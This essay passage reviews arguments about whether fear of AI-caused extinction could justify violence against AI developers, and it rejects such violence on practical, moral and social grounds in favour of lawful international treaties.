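In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Eliezer Yudkowsky accepts that society has good reason to penalise a movement that benefits from violence, because otherwise its leaders could quietly send assassins and publicly disown them. But he thinks the penalty can become too large. If one violent stranger can ruin a movement, its opponents gain by provoking someone to violence, and he says some supporters of faster AI development have been taunting safety advocates in this way. *Rejecting Violence* describes a hypothetical in which opponents stage an attack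 themselves, though there is no evidence that anyone has done so.

### Cooperation between states

*Rejecting Violence* claims that China's government tolerates no violence by private groups and would stop dealing with any movement that used it. This is conjecture, and even if true, it would have a limited effect, because governments negotiate treaties with each other and Chinese and American diplomats could discuss AI without meeting campaigners. However, scientists and private organisations often help prepare such talks, and the stigma of violence could exclude them.

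Suspicion between governments seems a more serious danger. If an unknown attacker damaged a major American data centre, officials who already believe that China is behind domestic opposition to AI might suspect China of the attack too. Chinese officials might similarly suspect the United States of an attack on one of their sites. A treaty would depend on each side believing that the other was keeping its promises, and an anonymous attack could weaken that trust even if neither government was involved. None of the attacks so far has been large enough to test this.

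### Whether fear of extinction implies violence

After April 2026, some critics argued that the safety movement's beliefs lead logically to violence. Yudkowsky reports the argument in order to answer it, and *Terrorism is bad actually* describes a taunting version, in which people who truly feared AI would already be bombing data centres. Set out in full, it would go roughly like this:

1. Superhuman AI will probably kill everyone.
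2. People should do whatever they can to prevent that.
3. Violence against AI developers would prevent it, or at least make it less likely.
4. So anyone who believes the first claim should use violence.

Some critics infer that people who say AI could kill everyone must be insincere if they remain peaceful. Others, as Yudkowsky describes them, infer that the belief must be false because it could be used to justify something terrible. He rightly calls this a fallacy, since whether AI can kill everyone depends on AI, not on whether anyone has thrown a firebomb. He answers the charge of insincerity by noting that many people after 1945 sincerely expected a nuclear war but did not attack the owners of uranium mines. They worked for agreements to limit the spread of nuclear weapons because those might help.

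Yudkowsky mainly rejects the third step. He argues that rivals would replace anyone a violent person removed, so only force that governments apply everywhere, under rules everyone knows in advance, could stop superhuman AI. Someone who pays his taxes can expect the state to leave him alone, but nobody can be sure what will satisfy a stranger with a firebomb. Under the treaty Yudkowsky wants, Altman would be as safe as anyone else as long as he did not build a superintelligence.

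His proposal does involve violence as a last resort. In 2023 he wrote that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", and he complains that opponents have since misquoted this as a call to bomb data centres in general. Besides the legal difference, an airstrike on the one site defying a worldwide ban would keep the ban in force, while a private attack on one site would leave all the others running.

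The airstrike could still start a war. Yudkowsky doubts that North Korea, if it built a secret data centre, would answer a conventional strike with nuclear weapons, but he would accept the risk. Someone could agree with his distinction between lawful and unlawful force and still think that risk too high. He has a better precedent for the treaty itself, since nine countries have nuclear weapons today, many fewer than experts feared in the 1960s, and no world dictatorship was needed to achieve that.

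He also tells young people tempted by violence to notice who is encouraging it. He argues that if opponents thought attacks would really hurt the AI industry, they would fear the attacks and not taunt anyone into trying. The advice is sensible, but the taunts are weak evidence about what works, because people who post them online may not have thought about the consequences at all.

Some critics say that warnings about AI are a kind of incitement, since an unstable person will eventually act on them. Yudkowsky replies that leaders should ask their followers to be peaceful, as they have done, but cannot guarantee that everyone will obey. If a warning had to be safe for every listener, nobody could warn the public about a serious danger.

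### When the law fails to act

One commenter on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* accepted that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism, but denied that only states can provide it. In the 1640s the English Parliament fought Charles I in the name of rules he was breaking, and on this view those rules, rather than its official status, gave Parliament legitimacy. States can also be unpredictable and suppress people who try to hold them to account. The commenter expected people with no legal recourse to act in self-defence, and did not think everyone who did so would be deranged or mistaken.

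This is a difficulty for Yudkowsky because no government has yet passed the law he wants. Progress has been slow, but Americans who oppose AI still have recourse. They can vote, sue, strike and protest, and they have stopped dozens of data centres in those ways. The complaint of having no recourse is more persuasive from someone in a country with no frontier developers, who would share the danger but has no vote in the United States or China. Even then, an attack would not bring that person any closer to a treaty. Parliament also had an army, widespread support and a single king to defeat, none of which applies here.

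### Larger campaigns

Yudkowsky's argument about replacement deals mostly with attacks on one person or one company. A commenter on *Rejecting Violence* asked why it also assumed that attackers would target researchers rather than the buildings and factories AI depends on, and thought scattered cells might do better against a powerful state than an organised force would. A reader might then ask about a campaign large enough to remove much of the industry at once.

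Such a campaign would be more disruptive. If a fifth of the world's AI researchers died in one night, many others would be too frightened to work. But the attacks would have to happen almost all at once, because companies and governments would increase their protection after the first ones. That would take thousands of people in several countries, all willing to commit murder or serious sabotage and able to keep it secret. If 1,000 people knew of a plan and each had a 1% chance of giving it away, the chance of it staying secret would be about one in 23,000. Stop AI, for example, reported one of its own founders to the police because it feared what he might do.

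Scattered cells could avoid this problem because each would know little about the others, but they could not coordinate their attacks, so the industry would have time to recover between them. A worldwide ban would also need a great deal of coordination, but its supporters can organise in public, start with modest laws and try again after a defeat. So even someone who thinks a treaty very unlikely should think a successful campaign of violence even less likely.

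### Wrong even if it worked

All of these replies rest on the claim that violence would fail. *Terrorism is bad actually* separates that practical objection from two others. The deontological objection is that some acts, such as killing people who pose no immediate threat to anyone, are wrong whatever good might come of them. The other objection is that violence undermines the agreement that holds a society together. People throughout history have believed their own cause was the most important in the world. If each of them used violence whenever they felt sure enough, courts, elections and open argument would stop working, and everyone would be worse off, including those whose cause was right.

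The essay connects this social objection to the practical one. Terrorism tends to fail partly because people turn against anyone who breaks the agreement, even someone they sympathised with before. If people stopped reacting this way, violence would work better and become more common.

Several commenters found the practical objection inadequate. One wrote that the deontological reason is "the only real reason", and that people in the movement don't attack data centres because they don't like violence. Another thought that terrorism only appears to fail because people who win by it are later called liberators. This is partly true, but the statistical studies identify groups by what they did, not by what people called them afterwards.

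The practical objection also depends on facts that could change. If all of the world's frontier AI came from one building and nobody could rebuild it, the replacement argument would no longer apply, but killing the people inside would be no more acceptable. Nor is it enough to show that violence would probably fail, because someone who thinks extinction is at stake could believe that even a one-in-a-million chance of preventing it outweighs almost any harm. Anyone making the objection has to show that violence would probably make things worse, and much of the evidence for that is conjecture. The objection also gives potential victims little reassurance, since it makes their safety depend on how useful their deaths would be.

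Yudkowsky illustrates his view with a parent who kills puppies to cure a child's cancer, which does not help however desperate the parent is. A commenter thought this would not persuade the people who most need persuading, because the puppies have nothing to do with the cancer, whereas an attacker believes an AI executive is helping to cause the danger. The attacker also thinks that removing the executive might gain time or frighten others into stopping. A useful reply has to explain why it would do neither.

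A firm moral rule against violence is better protection from this kind of mistake. People who are frightened, angry or ill are poor judges of whether their own case is the exception, and an attacker who misunderstands how the AI industry works will still kill people. The rule must allow lawful force, or it would also forbid police from stopping an armed attacker or governments from enforcing a treaty. It will not restrain someone who has already decided that preventing extinction overrides every other duty, and the practical argument may be the only one such a person will listen to.
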